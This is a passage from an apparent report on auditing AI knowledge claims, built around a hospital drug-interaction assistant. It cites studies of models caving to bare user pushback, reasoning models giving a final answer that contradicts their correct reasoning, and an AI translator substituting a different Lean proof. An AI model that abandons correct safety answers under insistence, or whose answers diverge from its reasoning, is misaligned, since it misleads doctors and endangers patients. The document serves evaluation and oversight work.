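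Whether pushback helps overall also depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Accuracy rises only when a is below c/(c + k), which is 76% for Qwen3-4B with long replies. If the hospital assistant had the same rates for every question, asking "Are you sure?" would raise its accuracy on rare pairs from 70% to about 73%, but lower it on common pairs from 99% to about 86%. Doctors who routinely question the assistant could therefore make its answers less accurate.

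*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports less success with empty challenges. Qwen2.5-7B had already repeated 81 wrong answers once. Further requests to answer again corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%. The studies may not conflict, since Tran's follow-ups asked for brief answers and Lee's gains depended on long replies. Multiple-choice questions also leave only three other options after a model drops its first choice.

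Under pressure, a reasoning model can switch to a wrong answer while its written reasoning stays correct. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports this as the most common failure of strong reasoning models over eight rounds of pressure. The auditor should therefore compare the reasoning with the final answer, because a model may correctly reason that a pair of drugs is dangerous and still tell an insistent doctor that it is safe.

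### Caving and proper revision

An auditor has to test that an assistant gives up a claim when shown a real defeater, but not when someone merely insists the claim is wrong. If the auditor tested only for sycophancy, an assistant that never changed its answer would pass, even if it kept calling a pair of drugs safe after the hospital showed it a warning.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this distinction in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They counted how often a model abandoned a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one without giving reasons, and how often it corrected a wrong answer when given a relevant reference note. The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

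| Model | Gave way to pressure | Corrected itself after a note | Corrected itself when the user claimed the same content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Training models not to cave when challenged often made them worse at revising answers they should have changed. On one set of fact-checking questions, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's caving by 32.9 points but also reduced its corrections after a note by 53.7 points. Training for both goals together reduced the trade-off but did not eliminate it. These models are small, and larger ones may be better at resisting bad challenges while still accepting valid corrections.

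Other models revise too little. *DeltaLogic* (2026) changed a premise in short logic problems and checked whether models changed their conclusions. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell from 66.7% on the original problems to 46.7% after the change, though the test had only 30 problems. Models did better in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). On average, every model tested became more confident in a hypothesis after supporting evidence and less confident after contrary evidence, and most gave inconclusive results little weight.

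The notes in Ma and colleagues' test always support the right answer, so a model that simply adopted whatever answer the last message suggested would get a perfect score for revision. Tran's results suggest this is a real risk, because models often copied the answer the user supplied. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) offers a better design, which compares messages that contain a clinical claim with messages that only name an answer, and uses true and false versions of each.

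The hospital's auditor could combine these ideas in a paired test. After the assistant says that two drugs are safe to take together, she copies the conversation several times and adds a different message to each copy.

| Message | Proper response |
|---|---|
| "Please answer again." | Keep the answer (this is the control) |
| "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Recheck, and keep the answer unless the check finds a problem |
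| "I think they're dangerous together." | The same |
| A safety notice about bleeding in patients who took both drugs | Withdraw the answer and report the risk |
| A notice of similar length about a different pair | Keep the answer |
| A notice that the reference work no longer updates one drug's entry | Express less confidence and look for another source |

The safety notice should describe what happened to the patients without stating that the pair is dangerous, so that the assistant can't pass by copying. Pharmacists should agree beforehand that the notice would change their own minds. The auditor should also run the test on wrong answers, including cases where the assistant calls a harmless pair dangerous, and repeat each message many times. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model that caves 20% of the time will appear never to cave if the tester records only its most likely answer.

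Suppose one assistant withdraws its answer after 90% of real notices and 60% of bare objections, a second after 10% and 2%, and a third after 85% and 8%. The second would rank first on a test that used only bare objections, even though it keeps its answer after 90% of real notices. The third is the best choice for the hospital because it withdraws its answer after most real notices but few bare objections.

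A user's insistence can sometimes be evidence. If a senior pharmacist thinks an answer is wrong, that is some reason to doubt it, even if she doesn't explain why. But the assistant usually can't verify who is typing, and anyone can claim to be an expert. It seems reasonable for the assistant to search again and ask for the pharmacist's reasons, but not to reverse its answer on her word alone.

### From successful attacks to a failure rate

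If testers make the assistant fail in 283 of 1,000 attempts, its failure rate in use is probably not 28.3%. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults so that developers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which estimates how the system will perform in use. Debug testing is like a driving lesson in which the instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres she finds hardest, so her mistakes there would be a poor guide to how often she will make them afterwards.

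To get a failure rate from difficult tests, the auditor can weight the results by their share of real use, as with the rare pairs earlier. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If P(x) is the probability of case x in the operational profile, Q(x) is the probability that the tester selected it, and F(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n tests is:

failure rate = (1/n) × Σ F(x) × P(x)/Q(x), summed over the tests

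The next table shows the results of an auditor's 250 tests of each of four kinds. The figures are invented, but the 3.2% error rate on plain questions is the ward error rate from the earlier illustration.

| Type of case | Failures in 250 tests | Failure rate | Share of real use | Adds to failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 8 | 3.2% | 90% | 2.9% |
| User objects without reasons | 50 | 20% | 8% | 1.6% |
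| False premise | 75 | 30% | 1.5% | 0.45% |
| Misleading document | 150 | 60% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| All | 283 | 28.3% | 100% | 5.2% |

The failure rate in use is about 5.2%, less than a fifth of the raw figure, and plain questions account for more than half of it. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points, nearly all of it from the plain questions, so testing more of them would improve the estimate's precision much more than testing more attacks.

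The weighting corrects only the mix of cases, so the tests within each row still have to resemble real cases. If testers spent a week refining one objection until it worked, its success rate is weak evidence of what happens when a doctor objects in her own words. The failure is still worth fixing, but the auditor should leave it out of the estimate.

Deliberate attackers choose whatever works. If someone learns that the assistant trusts a web page that anyone can edit, misleading documents may rise above 0.5% of cases. Zhao therefore treats security separately from reliability. The auditor can report the 5.2% for ordinary use, then state how much access and effort a successful attack required.

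## How the grounds required change with stakes and field

A hospital might use an assistant that fails on 5.2% of questions to find the right leaflet, but it would be reckless to let the same assistant approve prescriptions. The grounds that suffice for a claim seem to depend on how people use the claim. Philosophers disagree about whether this means knowledge itself depends on the stakes, and much of their debate concerns two stories about a bank.

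### The bank cases

In 1992, Keith DeRose described two cases in which a man has the same evidence, yet seems right to say he knows something in the first and right to say he doesn't in the second. In the first, he drives past his bank with his wife on a Friday afternoon, planning to deposit their pay. The queues are long, so he suggests coming back on Saturday. His wife points out that many banks close on Saturdays. He replies that he knows this one will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In the second case, the couple have also written a large cheque that will bounce unless they deposit the money before Monday, and his wife adds that banks sometimes change their hours. The man is as confident as before, but he admits that he doesn't know the bank will be open and goes in to check.

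In a 2005 book, Jason Stanley added more versions of the bank case. In one, Hannah urgently needs to deposit her pay to cover a bill she is unaware of, and she says she knows the bank will be open. In another, Hannah is aware of the bill, and her acquaintance Jill, who has nothing at stake, says that Hannah knows the bank will be open. Stanley thinks both statements are false.

Contextualists, including DeRose, think the man in the original stories speaks truly both times. They hold that the standard for "knowing" depends on the speaker's context, much as the standard for "tall" depends on whether the speaker means children or basketball players. The main objection is that people don't seem to notice the shift. Someone who calls a child tall will readily explain that she meant tall for a six-year-old, but a man who first said he knew and then said he didn't would more likely admit a mistake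 than explain that he had used two standards. Contextualism also seems to imply that Jill speaks truly, since nothing in her own context raises the standard.

Stanley defends pragmatic encroachment, the view that the stakes for a believer help determine whether she knows something, whoever is speaking. The usual argument is that people can rely on what they know when deciding what to do. The man in the second story can't rely on the bank being open, so he doesn't know that it will be. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath have made a similar argument about justification. The main objection is that this makes knowledge depend on things that have no bearing on whether the belief is true. For example, Hannah could stop knowing the bank's opening hours when a bill arrives and know them again after borrowing money from a friend.

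Traditional invariantism holds that the standard for knowledge stays the same and that stakes change only what a person should do or say. The man may know in both stories, but in the second it would be misleading to say so, because his wife would take it to mean that they needn't check. Jessica Brown supports this view with the case of a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning and rereads the notes before removing a kidney. A nurse explains that the surgeon of course knows which kidney it is but still shouldn't operate without checking. The main objection is that invariantists have to explain why the man's denial that he knows seems true and not merely prudent. They also have to give up the attractive idea that people can always act on what they know.

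Surveys haven't settled whether knowledge depends on the stakes. David Rose and colleagues tested bank cases in many countries and reported in 2019 that the stakes made little difference to whether people said the character knew. Ángel Pinillos had found a clearer effect in 2012, when he asked how many times a student must proofread an essay before the student knows it has no typos. The median answer was two when little depended on the essay and five when a lot did. An invariantist can reply that people were answering how often the student should check.

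### What an auditor would record

Suppose the hospital assistant says two uncommon drug pairs are safe, with equally good evidence for each. At worst, the first pair could cause drowsiness, while the second could cause fatal bleeding. The three views lead to different audit records.

- A contextualist would state the standard behind her verdict. A vendor's claim that the assistant "knows" about both pairs might be true by the standard of a sales meeting and false by hers.
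- A defender of pragmatic encroachment would record what was at stake for each patient, and might find that the doctor knew the first pair was safe but not the second. The record would have to include stakes that the doctor was unaware of, such as a clotting disorder missing from the patient's notes.
- An invariantist would give both answers the same verdict on their grounds. She would then report separately whether the doctor should have acted on each one without checking.

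All three would have told the doctor to check the second pair. The invariantist's layout seems the most practical for an audit, even for someone who rejects her theory. If the hospital later uses the assistant for something riskier, the finding about its grounds still holds, and only the finding about what to do with its answers has to change.

### Turning the stakes into a threshold

An auditor can make the second finding with the threshold rule from the discussion of calibration, under which an answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right exceeds t. The stakes determine t, because t/(1 − t) is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one, both compared with giving no answer. The next table applies three thresholds to the hospital's invented accuracy rates, with the expected score per answer in brackets. A right answer scores 1 point.

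| Threshold | Harm of a wrong answer ÷ benefit of a right one | Common pairs (99% right) | Uncommon pairs (96% right) | Rare pairs (70% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Pass (0.98) | Pass (0.92) | Pass (0.40) |
| 0.9 | 9 | Pass (0.90) | Pass (0.60) | Fail (−2.00) |
| 0.98 | 49 | Pass (0.50) | Fail (−1.00) | Fail (−14.00) |

Even the answers about common pairs are not adequately justified when a wrong answer does more than 99 times as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong "safe" could kill a patient, the ratio might well be in the thousands, and the doctor would need a second source for every pair.

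The threshold also depends on what the assistant claims. A 70% chance that a pair of drugs is dangerous is a strong reason not to prescribe it, at least if another drug would do, but the same chance that it is safe is a poor reason to prescribe it. An auditor who sets one threshold for all answers about drug interactions will be too lenient about reassurances or too strict about warnings.

The rule compares answering with abstaining, whereas the man outside the bank can also check. If a check always settles the matter, it is worth making when:

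(1 − p) × harm of an error > cost of checking

Suppose looking up a pair takes the doctor two minutes, and an error is as bad as losing 100 minutes. The expected harm of skipping the check is 1 minute for a common pair, 4 for an uncommon pair and 30 for a rare one, so she should look up uncommon and rare pairs. If an error is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, she should look up common pairs as well. The bank stories also differ only in the harm of an error.

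### The FDA's framework for credibility

Regulators rarely state a threshold as a number. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, sets out a seven-step process. The guidance applies to models that produce information for regulators about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, so it wouldn't cover the hospital assistant, but an auditor could borrow its ideas.

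The framework assesses a model's credibility for a given context of use. Mondaq's *FDA publishes its first draft guidance on use of artificial intelligence* explains this context as the model's specific role and scope in addressing a question. The evidence a company must provide depends on the model's risk in that context, which consists of model influence (how much the model's output contributes to a decision compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how much harm a wrong decision could do).

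In one of the FDA's examples, a company wants to use a model to decide which trial participants can skip inpatient monitoring after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The company would rely on the model alone, and a mistake could kill a participant, so both the model's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision are high. In another example, a model checks how full vials are, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, which reduces the model's influence.

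The threshold rule has no separate term for influence, but an auditor can add one. Suppose a wrong answer from the hospital assistant does 49 times as much harm as a right answer does good, so the threshold is 0.98. If a pharmacist then reviews every prescription and catches 90% of the assistant's errors, the ratio falls to 4.9 and the threshold to about 0.83, so the answers about uncommon pairs now pass. The lower threshold holds only if the pharmacist doesn't consult the same assistant and doesn't become less careful because she trusts it.

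The FDA's framework was still a nonbinding draft that companies could replace with other suitable approaches, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a vendor's guide updated on 18 October 2026.

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Courts have to decide whether a jury may hear a machine's conclusions. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party presents an AI system's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives the example of a face-recognition match presented by someone who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. If a patient sued the hospital, it could face a similar problem when offering the assistant's answer as evidence that two drugs were safe together.

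Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Under the May 2026 version, the party offering the evidence would have to show that the evidence will help the court, is based on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert witness, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

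The draft note on the rule lists questions that would suit any audit of knowledge claims. Judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether its training data represents the people concerned, what records it keeps, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this with expert testimony on how the system was trained and evidence, such as validation studies, of a low error rate. The note's default requirement is something like the transparency that Durán rejects, but his kind of reliability evidence can substitute for it.

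The party has to show that the method is more likely than not to be reliable. This 50% threshold applies to the claim that the method is reliable, not to each output, so a method that is right 51% of the time wouldn't necessarily qualify. The threshold is the same in a dispute over a small debt as in a murder trial. The law accounts for the difference in stakes later, when it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

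The rule is not in force. An earlier version, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of basic scientific instruments, and most commenters found that term too broad. Commenters also disagreed about whether courts should always require an expert or whether good validation tests should be enough. The committee revised the text in May 2026 but didn't recommend it. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) reports that the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study in June. The next step was a session with technical experts, which LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) listed for 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

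### The US procurement requirement

The US government already requires the language models it buys to answer factual questions truthfully and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This requirement, called truth-seeking, is one of two principles in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo published in December 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget, which issues instructions to federal agencies. The other principle is ideological neutrality. The memo implements President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

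Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter applying the requirement. According to Lawfare, agencies must at least request certain documents from vendors, including acceptable use policies.

The truth-seeking principle covers much of what an auditor would want, but it sets no error rate and doesn't distinguish between uses, so the same wording applies to a model that summarises meetings and to one that advises doctors in a military hospital. An auditor could test compliance with the principle using blacked-out and complete documents like those of Şenol and colleagues, plus some that contradict each other. The agency would still have to decide which error rates to accept, and the FDA's two components of risk would be a reasonable starting point.

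### Why mathematics is stricter

Mathematicians require stronger grounds than any of these standards do, although a wrong theorem rarely hurts anyone. So how much evidence a field requires must depend on more than the kind of stakes in the bank stories.

Mathematicians require proof partly because they build long arguments on earlier results. If a proof relies on 100 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. It also makes sense to insist on a proof where people can produce one, as they often can in mathematics, whereas nobody can prove that two drugs are safe together in every patient.

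Different fields can apply different standards to the same claim. Part of the Yang–Mills problem is to establish whether a theory that physicists use to describe fundamental forces has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) explains that many physicists assume it does because the theory's predictions match real-world data, but mathematicians want a proof. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that a model had found a proof for this part of the problem, but it gave the 1,147 pages only to a committee of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced before releasing them. Until the proof is released, mathematicians have little more than the company's word for it.

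OpenAI was more open with an earlier set of results. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts, produced by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a machine-checkable proof.

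The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that the error invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. These seventeen manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an error rate, since few people had read the rest. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant to him, only one of which had a machine-checked proof. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the majority that lack a machine-checked proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model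 failed to solve.

### What a Lean check certifies

The machine-checkable proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for definitions, mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from Lean's axioms and results already accepted. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. An auditor also has to confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't use the keyword "sorry", which lets an author leave a gap. If the kernel works correctly, a proof that passes these checks establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms.

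The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied symbol by symbol may no longer express what its author intended. In the hospital illustration, suppose someone formally defined "safe together" as "neither drug slows the other's removal from the body". Lean could then certify two drugs as safe together even though both lower blood pressure and the combination is dangerous.

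Even experts make such mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal into Lean by hand. They reviewed each translation closely, then had AI models look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In another seven cases, the translation was sound but the published theorem was false as stated, usually because it omitted a trivial assumption. One paper's inequality fails in the simplest case because a logarithm makes the supposedly larger side zero while the smaller side is still positive.

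AI translations of mathematical statements into formal language vary widely in faithfulness. In *Beyond Compilation*, a majority of human reviewers judged 47 of 59 Lean statements faithful to their sources. An automated criterion accepted a similar number, 46, but disagreed with the human majority on five statements. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that three of seven apparently successful translations were unfaithful, including one that left a central definition blank and one that stated only half of an equivalence. By contrast, the human auditors in *M2F* (2026) found nothing to correct in a set of textbook statements. They used AI reviewers only to decide what to check first, because these reviewers might share the translator's mistakes.

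Finding formal proofs may soon be easier than checking that the theorems were translated correctly. By 2 October 2026, Lean had accepted submitted proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems that Browning and colleagues had translated. A person still has to compare each translated statement, and every definition it relies on, with the source.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

A faithful statement doesn't guarantee that the paper's own argument is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof they supplied wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but that didn't support the argument they had submitted.

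Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's best-known result. In September 2026, the company announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. The two versions also give different bounds on a pressure term and use different arguments to reach them. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

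Bastounis and colleagues explain that an AI translator succeeds as soon as Lean accepts some proof of the theorem. If the original argument has a gap, the translator therefore has an incentive to replace the argument. They also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. This result covers all possible texts, so a mathematician may still be able to check a particular one.

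How much this matters depends on which result the reader wants to use. A reader who needs only the Navier–Stokes theorem can rely on the Lean proof once experts have confirmed that its statement is the right one. But the Lean proof doesn't cover the paper's lemma with four derivatives, so anyone who wants to reuse that lemma has to check the written argument. An audit opinion on a machine-checked result should therefore list which statements the check covers and who compared them with the paper.

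The hospital needs to make the same comparison when it relies on a validation study of its assistant. The study may have tested whether the assistant correctly reports that the reference work lists no interaction between two drugs, while the doctor reads that they are safe to take together.

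## Why evaluators disagree, and how to measure their errors

Two auditors who read that validation study and the same logs could still disagree about whether the hospital assistant's answer was justified if one checks whether the assistant reported the entry correctly and the other checks whether the drugs are safe. Auditors may also disagree because they saw different documents, have different expertise, or made a mistake. The hospital needs to know the cause, since more training won't help an auditor who never received the logs.

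### Access, expertise, standards and error

A doctor sees only the assistant's answer and perhaps a link. The hospital's auditor can read the logs, and the vendor can inspect the model, its training data and its test results. The vendor might reasonably think an answer is justified because of tests nobody else has seen.

Experts also seem to disagree more when information is missing. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed how physicians graded answers in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a case lacked information that someone could have supplied, while genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

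Expertise can make the same answer justified for one reader and not for another. Suppose the assistant answers that two drugs are "safe together at standard doses if kidney function is normal" and links to the reference entry. A pharmacist opens the entry, confirms that it covers these doses and checks that the patient's latest kidney test is normal. She is justified in believing that this patient can take both drugs. The patient can read the same answer and open the same link, but he doesn't know whether his dose is standard or what his test result means. Without other evidence, he isn't justified in believing that the drugs are safe for him.

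The patient could look for other grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists five kinds of evidence that Alvin Goldman says a novice can use to judge experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, their interests and biases, and their track records. The patient might, for instance, rely on the record of the hospital's doctors when they use the assistant. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) argues that such a record is stronger if it shows complementarity, meaning that a person and an AI system together make fewer errors than either does alone. It warns that complementarity is only a relative measure, since a poor doctor and a poor assistant can improve on each other and still often be wrong.

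Evaluators can agree on all the facts and still apply different standards. An answer with a 96% chance of being right passes at a threshold of 90% but fails at 98%. Different definitions of knowledge may also explain why the philosophers and computer scientists surveyed earlier disagreed about whether models know things.

An evaluator can also be wrong, perhaps because she misread the entry or was tired after grading many answers that day. To separate these causes, the auditor can give every evaluator the same documents and written standard. Any remaining disagreement probably comes from differences in expertise or from error, and the auditor can measure how common it is.

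### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is the share of answers on which two graders agree, but this can mislead when errors are rare. Two graders who each passed 96% of answers at random, without reading them, would agree about 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each kept the same pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Suppose two pharmacists grade 1,000 ordinary ward answers, then another 1,000 from a set in which about half are wrong.

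| | Ordinary ward answers | About half wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the answer | 930 | 470 |
| Only pharmacist A fails it | 30 | 30 |
| Only pharmacist B fails it | 30 | 30 |
| Both fail it | 10 | 470 |
| Observed agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 92.3% | 50% |
| κ | 0.22 | 0.88 |

The pharmacists agreed on 94% of answers both times. But of the 70 ward answers that at least one of them failed, they agreed on only 10. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports a similar pattern among physicians. When most of a weak model's answers were wrong, the physicians' agreement was high but their κ was lower. An auditor should therefore publish the full counts along with κ.

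Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy. If both pharmacists use the same outdated reference work, their κ could be 1 while they are wrong about every pair whose entry has since changed. And a pharmacist who is always right will have a low κ with a careless colleague.

### Physicians and model graders

Experts' time is expensive, so developers often have a language model grade answers. These graders' agreement with experts varies. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), κ between medical experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 0.649 on open-ended exam questions. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports a κ of 0.861 between an automated grader and the majority vote of three physicians. Individual physicians averaged 0.810, but against a different reference, so this doesn't show that the software grades better than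 a physician. The physicians agreed least about whether an answer had applied its evidence properly, which is close to what auditors of justification have to judge. Their κ on that question ranged from 0.48 to 0.69.

Disagreement among experts limits how closely any grader can match them. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of items, with a κ of 0.512. A model that copied one physician perfectly would still have a κ of 0.512 with the other. Agreement can also depend on the criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which the best of five model graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends validating a model grader separately on each criterion.

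These comparisons don't cover lay graders. A lay grader can probably check whether a passage contains a quoted sentence, but may be unable to tell whether an entry about adults with healthy kidneys supports an answer about a particular person.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Suppose the hospital has a model grade 1,000 ward answers, of which 32 are wrong. The model catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct answers. On average, the results would be:

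| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 25.6 | 6.4 | 32 |
| Correct answers | 48.4 | 919.6 | 968 |
| All | 74 | 926 | 1,000 |

The grader flags 7.4% of answers as wrong, more than twice the true error rate of 3.2%, and about 65% of its flags are false. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones 30 to 1, so even a small rate of false flags can produce more false flags than there are real errors.

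If e is the true error rate, c the share of errors the grader catches and f the share of correct answers it wrongly flags, then:

reported rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Solving for e gives the correction:

e = (reported rate − f) ÷ (c − f)

Here that is (0.074 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.032. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model graders. To estimate c and f, experts grade a calibration set of answers that the model has also graded.

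The correction is only as accurate as those estimates. Suppose pharmacists find that the model wrongly flagged 10 of 200 correct answers. The estimate of f is 5%, but the true value could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. At 3%, the corrected error rate would be 5.7%, and at 9% it would be −2.3%, which is impossible. With 2,000 correct answers in the calibration set, the range for the corrected rate would narrow to roughly 2% to 4%, ignoring uncertainty in the other figures. The formula also becomes unstable when c is close to f, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. If a grader flags 60% of wrong answers and 50% of correct ones, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

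The formula also requires c and f to be the same in use as in the calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of items from scientific reviews. The model caught 87.1% of the similar pairs and correctly rejected 96.8% of the others. The study then used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs, acknowledging that this assumes the rates stayed constant. That assumption is doubtful for the hospital, because a grader may catch most errors about common drug pairs but few about rare ones, so rates measured on the wards could be wrong at the clinic.

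The hospital could instead use the model to decide which answers its pharmacists should read. They would recheck the 74 flagged answers and a random sample of the other 926, which still contain about six errors.

### When the scoring software fails

Sometimes the error is a simple fault in the scoring software rather than in a grader's judgment. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, May 2026) audited small open models with five versions of each prompt. On one benchmark of four-option science questions, the scoring software read only the first character of each response. This worked when the models replied with a letter. When a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models began with words such as "The" or "Let", and the software marked these responses wrong whatever answer they reached. Average apparent accuracy across the five main models fell from 79.6% to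 14.2%, with relative drops of 72% to 88% for individual models.

Karmakar and Chatterjee then rescored the same responses in two ways. Searching the text for phrases such as "Final answer" recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy on average. Having each model add a single letter after its reasoning recovered 102.7%, slightly more than had been lost. The five models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the fault was in the software and could also affect the scores of a much larger model. All five scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which should have alerted anyone who looked at the scores to a problem. A mismatch that lowered scores by only five points would be easier to miss.

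Calibration scores can change for similar reasons. Software can measure a model's confidence in option B as either the raw probability the model gives that letter or the letter's share of the total probability given to all the valid letters. For one model on one task, the expected calibration error was 89 points using the raw probability and 7 using the share. An auditor should keep the full responses so that others can rescore them, and state exactly how she calculated each figure.

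### Dividing the variation among its sources

Scores can vary with the questions, the prompt, the grader and chance. Generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed for human raters, estimates how much of the variation comes from each source and from their combinations. This requires every grader to grade the same answers, preferably more than once.

The results show which part of a test to enlarge. Suppose the hospital compares two versions of its assistant, and graders differ in which version they favour. The error variance of each version's average score is then:

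V(version × question) ÷ questions + V(version × grader) ÷ graders + V(remainder) ÷ (questions × graders)

Each V is the variance from one source. With invented values of 100, 4 and 200, a test with 100 questions and one grader has an error variance of 7. Increasing the number of questions to 1,000 reduces it only to 4.3, because the graders' term stays at 4. Using four graders on the original 100 questions reduces it to 2.5, with less than half as much grading as the 1,000-question test. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks graded by a model, where adding questions can't remove the grader's preference for a particular system.

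In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) used the theory to find where model graders' errors come from. They had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school maths lessons on several aspects of teaching, then compared the ratings with how much the pupils had learned. The table shows the largest sources of variation in the squared error, along with the effects of prompt and transcript.

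| Source | Median share of variation |
|---|---|
| Model | 7% |
| Prompt | 2% |
| Aspect of teaching | 8% |
| Transcript | 2% |
| Model, aspect and transcript in combination | 19% |
| Model, prompt and transcript in combination | 14% |
| All four in combination, plus unexplained variation | 24% |

The errors depended mostly on how a model handled a particular lesson, rather than on the model or prompt alone, so switching to another model or prompt probably wouldn't fix them. The estimate of the prompt's share of the error is very uncertain, though, with an interval from 0% to 58%. Learning gains are also a noisy measure of teaching, and errors on questions about drug interactions may follow a different pattern, so an auditor would have to repeat the analysis with her own questions and graders.

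### Whether equally good auditors can differ

Suppose an AI assistant called a pair of drugs safe despite a handful of case reports of bleeding among thousands of patients. Two experienced auditors review the answer using the same documents and standard, and neither can find a mistake in the other's work. One thinks the case reports made the answer unjustified, while the other thinks the bleeding was probably coincidental.

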